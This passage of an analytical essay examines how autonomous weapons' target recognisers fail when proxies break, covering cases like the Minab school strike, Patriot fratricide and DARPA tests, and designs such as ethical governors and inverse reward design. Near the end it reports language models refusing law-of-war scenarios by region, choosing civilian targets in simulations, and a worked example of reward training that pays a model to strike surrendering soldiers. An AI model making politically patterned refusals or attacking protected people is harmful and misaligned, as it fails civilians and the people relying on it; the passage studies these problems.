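| Sensing: viewing angle | A launcher shows a long tube from the side | The drone looks straight down | Mostly wrongful restraint, but attack if a timber lorry looks similar from above |
| Sensing: weather | A tank stands out from the ground | Snow or dust covers both | Mostly wrongful restraint |
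| Population: vehicles | Olive-green lorries belong to the army | The army has sold its old lorries | Wrongful attack |
| Population: dress | Camouflage clothing means a soldier | Labourers wear army surplus | Wrongful attack |
| Population: weapons | A rifle means a fighter | Herders carry rifles against thieves | Wrongful attack |
| Population: gestures | Surrendering soldiers raise their hands | Local fighters lie face down instead | Wrongful attack |
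| Adaptation: hiding | Military vehicles look military | Crews use nets, or civilian cars | Wrongful restraint, then attacks on civilians after retraining |
| Adaptation: decoys | Whatever looks like a launcher is one | The enemy builds plywood copies | Attacks on worthless objects and the people near them |
| Phase: collapse | Soldiers in uniform are fighting | Whole units give up or walk home | Wrongful attack |
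| Phase: occupation | Armed men from outside one's own army are enemies | A new local police force carries rifles | Wrongful attack |
| Phase: occupation | Enemy fighters wear uniform | Resistance fighters wear ordinary clothes | Wrongful restraint |

### A different angle and bad weather

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report by the news site Defense One, the program was first given recordings from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. The testers then switched to a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

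The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the result which change made the program perform worse. Simpson's figure also doesn't separate missiles the program missed from other objects it mistook for missiles. In a weapon, the first error would mean wrongly holding fire, and the second could lead to a wrongful attack.

The false confidence is more worrying than the low accuracy, because a weapon's threshold depends on the score. If this program picked out 100 objects with scores of about 0.9, an officer who trusted the scores would expect about 10 mistakes, but at 25% accuracy there would be 75. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls such a system brittle, and told Defense One that brittleness results when too much of the data comes from one vantage point.

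The Maven Smart System, an American platform that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help people choose targets, has had similar trouble. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Analysts presumably do worse in those conditions too, so the drop does not measure a weakness peculiar to the machine. Maven has also changed since then, so these figures are out of date.

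Some accuracy is lost before a weapon reaches any theatre. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the best object detectors for small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. A laboratory score is therefore a poor guide to performance in flight, even over familiar ground.

Armies rarely publish tests of their recognisers in unfamiliar terrain, and much of the recent writing on the subject relies on scenarios. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also describe a less obvious danger, in which developers train a weapon on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it until it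 does well there. The weapon may then do badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them. They do not measure this effect, but if they are right, an army cannot assume that a weapon will work in every landscape it was trained on.

In most of these cases, the weapon failed to detect its signature correctly. One way to distinguish them from cases where the signature is a poor guide to who may be attacked is to imagine that the weapon detects it perfectly. The Air Force program would then have recognised the missiles from above, but a weapon that recognised army lorries perfectly would still attack a farmer driving one.

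### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

The population of a theatre includes everything that flies over it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot batteries mentioned earlier shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Engineers had written Patriot's target profiles as rules, rather than having the system learn them from examples, and those rules classified an object mainly by how it flew.

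The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A British board of inquiry found that its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Those criteria covered many such missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower for Iraq. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained on generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working.

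The Tornado was flying in the way the rules described, so better measurement of its flight path would not have saved it. The proxy failed because friendly aircraft also descend fast towards a defended base.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in that war and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. Two fatal mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which would be an excellent result on a test range. But Patriots fired on eleven targets in these cases, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly. The rate per sortie is only a rough guide, since some aircraft passed several batteries and others passed none. Still, the planners knew that many friendly aircraft would be in the sky, because they had scheduled the flights.

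A similar accident happened over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Three American F-15E fighters crashed, and all six crew members ejected safely. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* relays a Wall Street Journal account in which a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot mistook the jets for enemies and fired three missiles. Iranian drones were attacking at the time, and Kuwaiti forces on high alert declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) reported that investigators were also examining whether ground-based defences had played a part, and mentioned speculation about a communications error or a faulty identification system.

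As far as anyone has reported, no trained recogniser chose those targets. If the Journal's account is right, people used a proxy of their own, treating an unexpected aircraft during a raid as an enemy. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American reservists at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Army investigators concluded that nobody had detected it, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Better sensors might have saved the reservists, but the F-15s were already on the radar screens.

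The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter jet* describes a later case, in which the pilot ejected near Oman and survived. Investigators have not yet established what brought the jet down.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported deaths range from more than 150, including at least 123 children (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*), to at least 175 (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). People approved the target and the missiles flew to fixed coordinates, so the attack was not autonomous. But an entry in a target database is also a proxy, because it stands in for a building's current use.

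The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* gives a timeline based on reporting about the Pentagon's investigation. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019, an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Later reviews of the building did not lead anyone to update the database either.

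Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to catch old or conflicting intelligence, officials familiar with the investigation said. It did not, though Zee News found no evidence that it had malfunctioned. The targeting platform had alerts prompting users to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

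These details come largely from unnamed officials. The Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months when The Straits Times wrote in October that officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections. It was still unpublished about nine months into the war, according to ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026).

The sensors had worked, since satellite images had shown a school in Minab for years. The database entry was presumably right when it was made and became wrong when the building became a school. Fixed installations are among the easiest targets for a machine to find. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that autonomous targeting works well in large offensives against targets without camouflage, and she notes that Iran's fixed military sites may fit that description. The building in Minab fitted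 it too, but being easy to find did not reduce the risk that an attack would hit civilians.

ABNA, an Iranian agency with an obvious interest in American failures, also relays a CNN report that AI-generated intelligence led American officials to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered the mistake when American forces moved to make the ship accept an inspection. The cargo was hidden, like the load under the farmer's canvas, and a weapon that sank ships on such evidence would have destroyed it before anyone could inspect it.

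### Marines in cardboard boxes

The best-known case of adaptation took place in an exercise. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robot with a camera that could detect approaching people. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told the writer Paul Scharre that engineers spent six days training the system on Marines who walked around in front of it. The next day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot from a distance undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one walked up dressed as a fir tree.

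A person watching the same video would have had little trouble recognising that someone was under the box. The system had apparently learned to detect the look of a walking human. That identified people perfectly for six days, but the Marines could defeat it without knowing anything about the software. A weapon that made the same error would have wrongly held its fire.

Soldiers at war have stronger reasons to try. According to Steckler, Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. China reportedly trains soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting the enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Matviyuk says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the Ukrainian front because of camouflage.

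Hiding mainly protects soldiers, but decoys can also endanger civilians. If an area has 10 real missile launchers and 30 plywood ones, some of them beside farmhouses, and the weapon cannot tell them apart, each target has a one in four chance of being real. The expected military advantage of each strike is then about a quarter of what it would be without decoys, while the danger to a family in one of the farmhouses is the same. A strike that was proportionate before the enemy built decoys may therefore be excessive afterwards, even if the weapon's sensors record the same image.

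### When an army collapses

A war can enter a new phase faster than an army can retrain a weapon. In February 1991, tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers surrendered during about four days of ground fighting.

Consider a weapon that attacks every group of fighting soldiers it meets and misses one surrender in ten. Early in the war, 2 of every 100 groups are surrendering. The weapon attacks the 98 others and, on average, 0.2 of the surrendering ones, so about 0.2% of its attacks are wrongful. Then the front collapses and 60 of every 100 groups are surrendering. The weapon attacks 40 fighting groups and 6 surrendering ones, and 13% of its attacks are wrongful:

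6 / (40 + 6) = 0.13

At best, the weapon recognises surrender as well as before. It might do worse, because people in a rout may give up in ways that prisoners in the training footage did not. Some will throw away their rifles and walk home. Lawyers could disagree about whether these people are surrendering, deserting or retreating, and a drone's camera shows only which way they are walking and that their hands are empty.

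During an occupation, a weapon can both miss insurgents and mistake friendly police for them. In Iraq after May 2003 the old army no longer existed, many insurgents wore ordinary clothes, and the occupiers were recruiting Iraqi policemen and giving them rifles. A weapon trained to recognise Iraqi uniforms would have missed most of the insurgents. If its developers had retrained it to recognise armed men in pickup trucks, it would have identified the police as targets. Human soldiers made the same mistake in September 2003, when American troops near Falluja killed at least eight Iraqi policemen whom they took for attackers.

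### How much can anyone predict?

A careful staff officer could write down all the correlations in the table before a campaign, but naming a correlation does not show how often it will fail.

The gap between foreseeing a failure and measuring it is smallest for sensing conditions. Simpson was not surprised by the Air Force result, since a program trained on oblique views was always likely to struggle from above. But nobody could have worked out the 25% accuracy from the angle alone. That required a test, which an army can run in peacetime with its own vehicles and its own snow. Maven has already moved from the deserts of America's counter-terrorism wars to the South China Sea, as the journalist Katrina Manson describes in an interview with The Wire China. The sea obviously looks different from a desert, but measuring the difference takes an experiment.

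Estimating how many surplus lorries farmers drive in an area takes fieldwork. Vehicle registrations, market photographs and people who have lived there can give a rough estimate. In the earlier lorry example, a change in this number alone raised wrongful attacks from 1% to 30%. War also moves people, so a count from the spring may be wrong by the summer.

Planners can predict what an adapting opponent will try to do, but not how. The DARPA engineers knew that the Marines would try to avoid detection, because that was their task, but few people would have expected a Marine to walk around disguised as a fir tree. The changes that come with each phase of a war are familiar from history, but their timing is unknown. An officer can be sure that a losing army will produce more surrenders without knowing whether that will start tomorrow or next year.

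Developers also can't tell from a list of correlations in the world which ones a particular network has learned. They have to find out by testing, as with the agents in the mazes. Ten tests can break ten listed correlations one at a time. But several may break together, as in the Air Force experiment, and ten correlations that can each hold or fail allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

The kind of failure is therefore predictable, though the number of victims is not. Knowing the kind may be enough in law, because the duty to take precautions covers what attackers can reasonably foresee. An officer who knows that farmers in the area drive army lorries, but not how many do, has a reason to find out before launch. Sarah Yager, Human Rights Watch's Washington director, makes a similar argument about Minab in *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026). She says that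 even if nobody meant to hit a school, the US military had to take all feasible precautions and clearly did not.

### Would more data close the gap?

An engineer could reply that developers can fill any gap they can identify in the training data. If the data has no footage of launchers from above, they should film some.

This is largely right for sensing conditions. An army can photograph its own or captured vehicles from every side and in every season. Where it has no access to the real equipment, developers can generate synthetic images from the data they have, and Defense One notes that they increasingly do. A launcher has the same shape wherever it stands, so a good three-dimensional model can supply the missing angles.

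The reply also applies to Minab, where the missing fact was already in an American system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope an automated check against services such as Google Maps could flag such anomalies. Palantir, which makes Maven, later built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target, according to Zee News. The obstacles were slow institutions and haste. A replacement for the ageing target database was years behind schedule, and a government watchdog had pointed out its deficiencies in 2020.

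Surrender is much harder, partly because it is rare in the recordings. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon misses fewer than 1% of surrenders, developers must test it on n genuine surrenders without a single miss, where

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 299. Testers would need that many examples of surrender from every group that surrenders in a distinct way, in footage the weapon did not train on, with labels confirmed by somebody who knew what the soldiers intended. If the weapon misses even one, they need more.

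Self-driving cars show how much data a difficult environment can require. Steckler writes that the robotaxi company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars will operate, and that the cars still need remote human help in difficult situations. No army has comparable data for a country where it has never fought. Even the recordings armies have may be of little use. In 2024 the manager of a US Army AI project described its data as scattered "all over the place" and unlabelled.

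Some of the missing data does not exist. China's army last fought a major war in 1979, so there is no footage of its soldiers surrendering to drones. Developers could hire actors, but the actors would perform the surrenders that the developers imagine. Simulators are limited in the same way. A simulator can show a launcher from a new angle because the launcher's geometry is known, but it cannot predict how frightened conscripts will behave in a future war.

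More training data may also fix one error but cause another, which autonomous vehicle researchers call a "seesaw effect". In one case Steckler mentions, training on crash data taught vehicles to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often. Similarly, a weapon trained on many more surrenders might start sparing anyone who lifts an arm, and soldiers would soon exploit this by feigning surrender.

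Enemy adaptation limits the engineer's reply most, because every dataset describes what the enemy used to do. After another week of training on people in cardboard boxes, the DARPA system might well have detected the two Marines in the box, but the next eight Marines would then have had no reason to use one.

### Radars, submarines and incoming missiles

Engineers can be most confident about signatures that are hard for a target to lose. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, searches for radar emissions and dives at their source. Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat it as an example of an older autonomous weapon that behaves predictably because its tracking functions are simple.

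The Harpy's target is also unusually suitable. An air-defence radar has to emit to find aircraft, so its signature comes from the activity that makes it a military objective. If the crew switch it off to escape the Harpy, they also stop guiding missiles, which gives the attacker much of what it wanted. Airports and merchant ships use radar too, but typically with different frequencies and pulse patterns. Air forces can record these signals from across a border in peacetime, so good data can exist even for a theatre that has seen no fighting. Decoy transmitters can still waste munitions, and attacking a real radar beside a block of flats still raises the question of proportionality.

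Submarines have similar advantages. Civilians operate very few, and hardly any of those sound like a warship. Navies track one another's submarines for years before any war and build libraries of the boats' noise. A crew can make its boat quieter, but can't turn it into something that civilians also use. A submarine normally surrenders by surfacing, which changes its signature, so a weapon set for submerged targets can avoid attacking it.

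Guns that protect ships against incoming missiles are another case. Kayser and Pletsch (2023) explain in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, why such air defences have raised fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons. These defences stay in one place, their users are beside them, and their target profiles are simple.

The Patriot batteries of 2003 also defended fixed positions with their crews close by, and looked for a small number of objects in the sky. But they killed three airmen, because friendly aircraft nearby sometimes flew like missiles. So PAX's list needs another condition: nothing the commander wants to spare can share the target's signature. A ship's gun that fires only at small objects moving fast towards the hull just above the waves will usually meet this condition, unless a friendly aircraft flies the same approach.

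Even with submarines, a weapon that recognises the class perfectly cannot always identify the owner from that alone. Russia has sold Kilo-class submarines to China, India, Iran, Algeria and Vietnam, among others. A navy at war with one of these countries would need recordings of individual submarines, or a patrol area that the neutral countries' Kilos never enter.

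## Training protections into the machine

If a navy keeps its torpedoes away from neutral Kilo-class submarines, the torpedoes do not need to distinguish them from enemy ones. On land, soldiers and civilians often share the same roads, so an army may want the weapon to recognise whom to spare. Engineers could write the rules into its software or train it to recognise only the clearest protected cases. They could also have it infer what its developers meant by their stated objective, or build it around a large model whose training covered the law of war.

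### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who suggested using machines as bait, designed the best-known system of written rules with two colleagues. He called it an ethical governor, after the device with which James Watt kept steam engines at a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it works in five steps:

1. Sensors and recognition software report what they have found and how certain they are. The attack goes no further unless the certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
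2. The governor combines this report with the map and the mission orders to produce statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Those from the law of war apply on every mission, while those from the rules of engagement can change. A single match blocks the attack.
4. If nothing prohibits the attack, the governor checks whether an order requires it. If no order does, the weapon holds its fire.
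5. The governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. If even that harm is too great for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack.

The fourth step is stricter than the law, which allows soldiers to attack a lawful target but does not oblige them to.

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation in 2009. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside the zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but probably kill the people in the taxi.

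This design suits rules that depend on facts already on a map or in an order. It could even protect the bridge in the commander's order, which the law does not protect. The staff would add a prohibition on damaging the bridge and remove that prohibition when the brigade no longer needed to cross.

Surrender is harder, because the program relies on other software to detect it. When that software reports a surrender, the weapon reclassifies the soldier as a non-combatant and calls friendly forces to take him prisoner. Arkin's team openly assumed that accurate recognition would become possible. If the recogniser misses one surrender in ten, even a governor with flawless logic will permit one in ten attacks on surrendering soldiers. The system would probably also have missed the two Russians with their cardboard sign, because it had no rule for cardboard signs.

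For proportionality, the prototype used a table with five levels of military importance and four levels of expected civilian harm. A target at importance level 2 justified low harm, one at level 3 or 4 justified medium harm, and only one at level 5 justified high harm. The team called these values purely hypothetical. An army would have to supply the real ones, and experts do not agree on what they should be.

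Arkin told the science writer Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he said.

### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much simpler system, minimally-just AI, which deals only with what is clearly forbidden. They think reasoning about everything the law permits, as Arkin's governor is meant to do, is complicated enough to introduce fatal errors of its own.

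People choose the target in the usual way and load it into a weapon, such as a missile. The weapon carries a recogniser with a short list of things to avoid, including the red cross, protected sites and signs of surrender. As it approaches, it scans the area it is about to hit. If it finds something on the list that the planners did not expect, it aborts the strike and records why.

The missile can cancel a strike but never start one, so a mistake by the recogniser can waste a strike or fail to prevent a bad one, but it cannot create a new victim. Such a missile might have spared the school at Minab, which was missing from the planners' database, but only if it could recognise a football pitch and playground markings from the air or carried a list of schools from a better source. It would probably not have saved the aid workers in Gaza, whose logos did not show up on the drone's camera at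 night.

The device's benefit also depends on how officers respond to it. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes, 20 of which are mistaken attacks on sites with a protective emblem. A recogniser that detects 60% of emblems would stop 12 of them. If it also reports an emblem that isn't there in 1% of the other 980 strikes, the army loses about 10 useful attacks, which seems a small loss. But officers who trust the device may check their targets less carefully. If mistaken strikes rise from 20 to 60 as a result, the device stops 36 and lets 24 through, four more than the army made without it.

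An enemy could counter this by painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is perfidy, and that an army can detect it by comparing the emblems it sees with the Red Cross's records. Once planners establish that an emblem is false, they can enter it in the target file, and the missile will no longer treat it as unexpected. The missile therefore does not protect a real hospital that planners have wrongly judged to be fake.

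An enemy could also try to hide a real emblem from the recogniser. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on a stop sign, and software misread it as a 45 mph speed sign every time. A second team found no errors in the same set-up when the software had to find the sign in the scene first. The first team had cropped the pictures by hand, which made its attack look more practical than it was. Galliott and Scholz accept that this needs more research, and want developers to share their code and pictures so that others can test them.

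The bigger gap is that the list has no entry for an unmarked van carrying wounded soldiers, or for a farmer with potatoes under a canvas sheet. An unconscious soldier is also protected, but looks much like a sleeping soldier, who is not. Minimally-just AI is a good answer to mistakes that a glance at the target could have prevented, and armies could fit it to ordinary guided weapons as well as autonomous ones.

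### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Both designs rely on somebody having thought of the case in advance. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to handle cases that nobody had considered. They start from the fact that a developer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what she wants in those situations but little evidence of what she wants elsewhere.

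A system using their method therefore keeps a set of candidate rewards, any of which might be the one she really intended. For each candidate, it calculates how likely she would have been to write the reward she did:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well a system that follows the stated reward in the training environment scores on the true reward. β represents how good the developer is at writing rewards. The system then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each candidate true reward is, and chooses the action with the best worst-case result across a sample of probable candidates.

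Suppose a simulation contains only enemy tanks and city buses. The developer awards a drone 10 points for hitting a tank and takes away 100 for hitting a bus. In the field, the drone meets an armoured bulldozer, which has tracks and steel plates but never appeared in training. Consider three rewards the developer might have had in mind:

| Candidate | Tank | Bus | Armoured bulldozer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
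| A | +10 | −100 | +10 |
| B | +10 | −100 | −50 |
| C | −10 | −100 | +10 |

Let β be 0.5. For simplicity, assume the simulation has one tank and the developer could only write a reward that makes the drone attack it or one that makes the drone spare it. She would write an attack reward with a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%, if she wanted the tank hit, and would write one by mistake only 0.7% of the time if she wanted it spared. The stated reward therefore almost rules out candidate C.

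It cannot distinguish A from B, because they give identical results in a simulation without bulldozers. Their probabilities therefore stay at their starting values, say 90% for A and 10% for B. A drone that maximised the average score would attack the bulldozer, since attacking scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 and holding fire scores 0. A drone that chose by the worst case would hold fire, because attacking could lose 50. An ordinary recogniser that knows only tanks and buses would probably classify the bulldozer as a tank, and the drone would attack without weighing A against B.

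Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot that had to cross a small map to a target. The training map had dirt and grass, and the developer did not account for lava in the reward. In the test maps, 5% of the ground was lava. The robot that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than one that optimized the reward as written.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of the farmer's lorry. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, and the stated reward was based on only one of them. In the test, some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The literal robot could go to these squares, but the cautious one went to a target that both sensors agreed on. Similarly, a drone might be able to detect both olive paint and military radio signals, and have trained where every army lorry had both.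 Its stated reward is based only on the paint. In the new theatre, it finds an olive lorry with no radio signal. A reward based on the radio would have worked equally well in training, so a cautious drone would leave the lorry alone.

This may be the most useful idea in the method for a weapon, since it turns a correlation that breaks in a new theatre into a reason to stop. It has limits, though:

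- **The facts must reach the sensors.** If the drone has no radio detector, every candidate reward it can form depends on things that are the same for soldiers and farmers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that the method cannot be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true reward.
- **Recognisers get in the way.** The robot did much worse when software first sorted each square into one of the known types and the stated reward depended on that label. The method then had to find a reward, written in terms of the raw sensor data, that explained behaviour planned on the labels. It also had to work out how uncertain that reward was. Many weapons would work in this way.
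- **The tests were tiny.** The method requires the system to plan repeatedly under different rewards, which was slow even on these maps.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the probable reward functions. This would also steer the drone away from the bulldozer.

### What abstention costs

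Abstention means declining to act because the evidence is too uncertain. It does little harm when a robot is crossing a map, but it can cause an army to lose battles.

Suppose the drone meets 100 vehicles in a day. Eighty are familiar tanks, 15 are bulldozers the enemy is using to clear a path through a minefield, and five are bulldozers a town is using to clear rubble. If the drone leaves all 20 bulldozers alone, it spares the five civilian drivers but lets the enemy open the path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this kind of drawback, writing that a cautious robot avoids lava but would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

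An enemy can also exploit abstention. If a drone spares whatever it does not recognise, a tank crew can protect their vehicle by making it unrecognisable, for example by welding a shed onto it. Unlike a painted red cross, the shed is not perfidy, because it does not claim protected status.

The worst-case rule also depends on which outcome is scored as zero. In the bulldozer example, holding fire scores 0 whether or not the bulldozers are the enemy's. But if holding fire could let enemy bulldozers through and lead to an assault that kills 30 soldiers, it also has a bad worst case, and the rule may favour attacking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their results changed with the reference point they chose. For a weapon, that choice partly decides who bears the risk of a mistake. The law gives some guidance. It presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, but it does not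 extend that presumption to every unfamiliar vehicle.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that systems will eventually refer such questions to their designers. Here, a single answer about bulldozers could not settle all 20 cases, because the enemy and the town use the same kind of bulldozer. The drone would need to send a separate query about each one, over a radio link that the enemy may be jamming.

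### DARPA's attempts to match and measure human judgement

Inverse reward design assumes that there is a true reward to recover. DARPA started a programme called In the Moment for decisions on which trusted experts disagree (DARPA, 2022). Its manager, Matt Turek, said that ordinary methods of evaluating AI would not work for these decisions because they need people to agree on the right outcomes. DARPA chose medical triage for the programme, where medics must decide whom to treat first. According to DARPA (2023), one group of contractors would measure how experts decide, another would build algorithms that decide in the same way, and a third would test whether people were willing to delegate decisions to the algorithms.

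*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, tests language models matched to individual medics. The researchers give a medic a series of hard choices and score a few of his tendencies, such as how far he favours casualties from his own unit or puts his own safety first. They then set a model to the same scores. When 64 military medical staff had to choose between a model matched to them and an unmatched baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

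They also trusted a model more if its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a contractor's account of its own work, describes a second phase that began in April 2025 and extends the research to cybersecurity and to decisions that people hand over to the machine entirely.

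This improves on averaging the answers of a crowd because it makes clear whose judgement the machine is copying. A headquarters could in principle match a weapon to a particular general's view of acceptable risk, but that view could still be wrong. Additional Protocol I allows no distinction among the wounded except on medical grounds, so a machine that copied a medic's preference for his own unit could break the law when enemy wounded were among the casualties. Choosing between patients is also quite different from choosing whom to attack, so the 85% figure is not evidence about targeting.

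A second programme, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, aims to develop tests that measure how ethically difficult a planned use of autonomy is and how ready a given system is for it. Sending a torpedo against a submarine would presumably score as easier than sending a drone over a road that farmers use. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for a systematic breakdown of the values involved, ways of quantifying them and a prototype for running the tests. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach.

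Such tests would help an army only if they included the right questions. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) suggest asking whether a weapon that recognises people can tell when someone is wounded or surrendering, whether it can assess their surroundings, and whether it still works when people change their appearance. Testers can get some answers about surrender from prisoners, but for proportionality they would first have to decide whose answers to use.

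### Large models on law-of-war scenarios

The best large language model did very well on the multiple-choice test of American military law described earlier. Planning a lawful attack is harder, because the model isn't told which rule matters.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed, and asked for a course of action in each. Specialists in military law had turned the rules into checklists, which three language models used to mark the plans. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plan respected, and the identification score is the share that the model mentioned.

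| Model | Identification | Compliance | Refused to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Three large models that anyone can download scored between 75.6% and 82.2% on compliance. The small models in the bottom half of the table often approved strikes on hospitals with no sign of having recognized them as hospitals. The best models made subtler mistakes, mostly in weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Disproportionate force was the largest category of violation across all nine models, at 38%. The checklists had to specify an answer on proportionality that experts would dispute, so some of these violations may be differences of opinion.

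The top scores also call for some caution because the three models that did the marking, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, were among the nine tested.

The small models matter most for weapons, since a drone has little room for computers. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop, where they took about half a minute to reach a decision. Engineers can shrink a model further by storing its numerical values less precisely, but this sharply reduced compliance. At the lowest precision, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. It still took 17 seconds on average to decide, while a man who raises his hands in front of a diving drone may have less than two.

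Refusals were a poor form of abstention. The three models at the top of the table refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. None of the nine models refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence and legal problems there were comparable. The refusals seem to have depended more on the politics of a place than on legal doubt. A weapon that behaved this way would hold fire in some wars but not others, for reasons unrelated to anyone's protected status.

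### From stating the rule to following it

Li and colleagues found that models which identified more constraints also broke fewer. They conclude that most violations happen because a model fails to identify a constraint, not because it fails to follow one it has identified. That is plausible, but the correlation can't establish it, since a weak model would probably do badly at both tasks anyway. Counting the cases in which a model identified a constraint and then broke it would settle the matter.

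Longer simulations give models more chances to drift from the rules. In Drinkall's 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 all chose civilian targets at some point, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Nobody had trained these older models for the task, but each had lawful options to choose from.

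Training by reward could widen the gap. Take a model that can describe surrender perfectly, and suppose a developer trains it further on Ukraine's 2025 points, with 12 for a kill and 1.3 for the drone it uses up. Reviewers catch a share q of the strikes on surrendering soldiers and deduct a penalty F for each. The strike still pays on average unless

F > (12 × (1 − q) − 1.3) / q

If reviewers catch one such strike in five, the penalty has to exceed 41.5 points. With a smaller penalty, training would reward the model for attacking people it can correctly describe as protected. This could happen even if the model still defined surrender correctly, just as the robot arm described earlier registered where an object was but reached for the wrong place.

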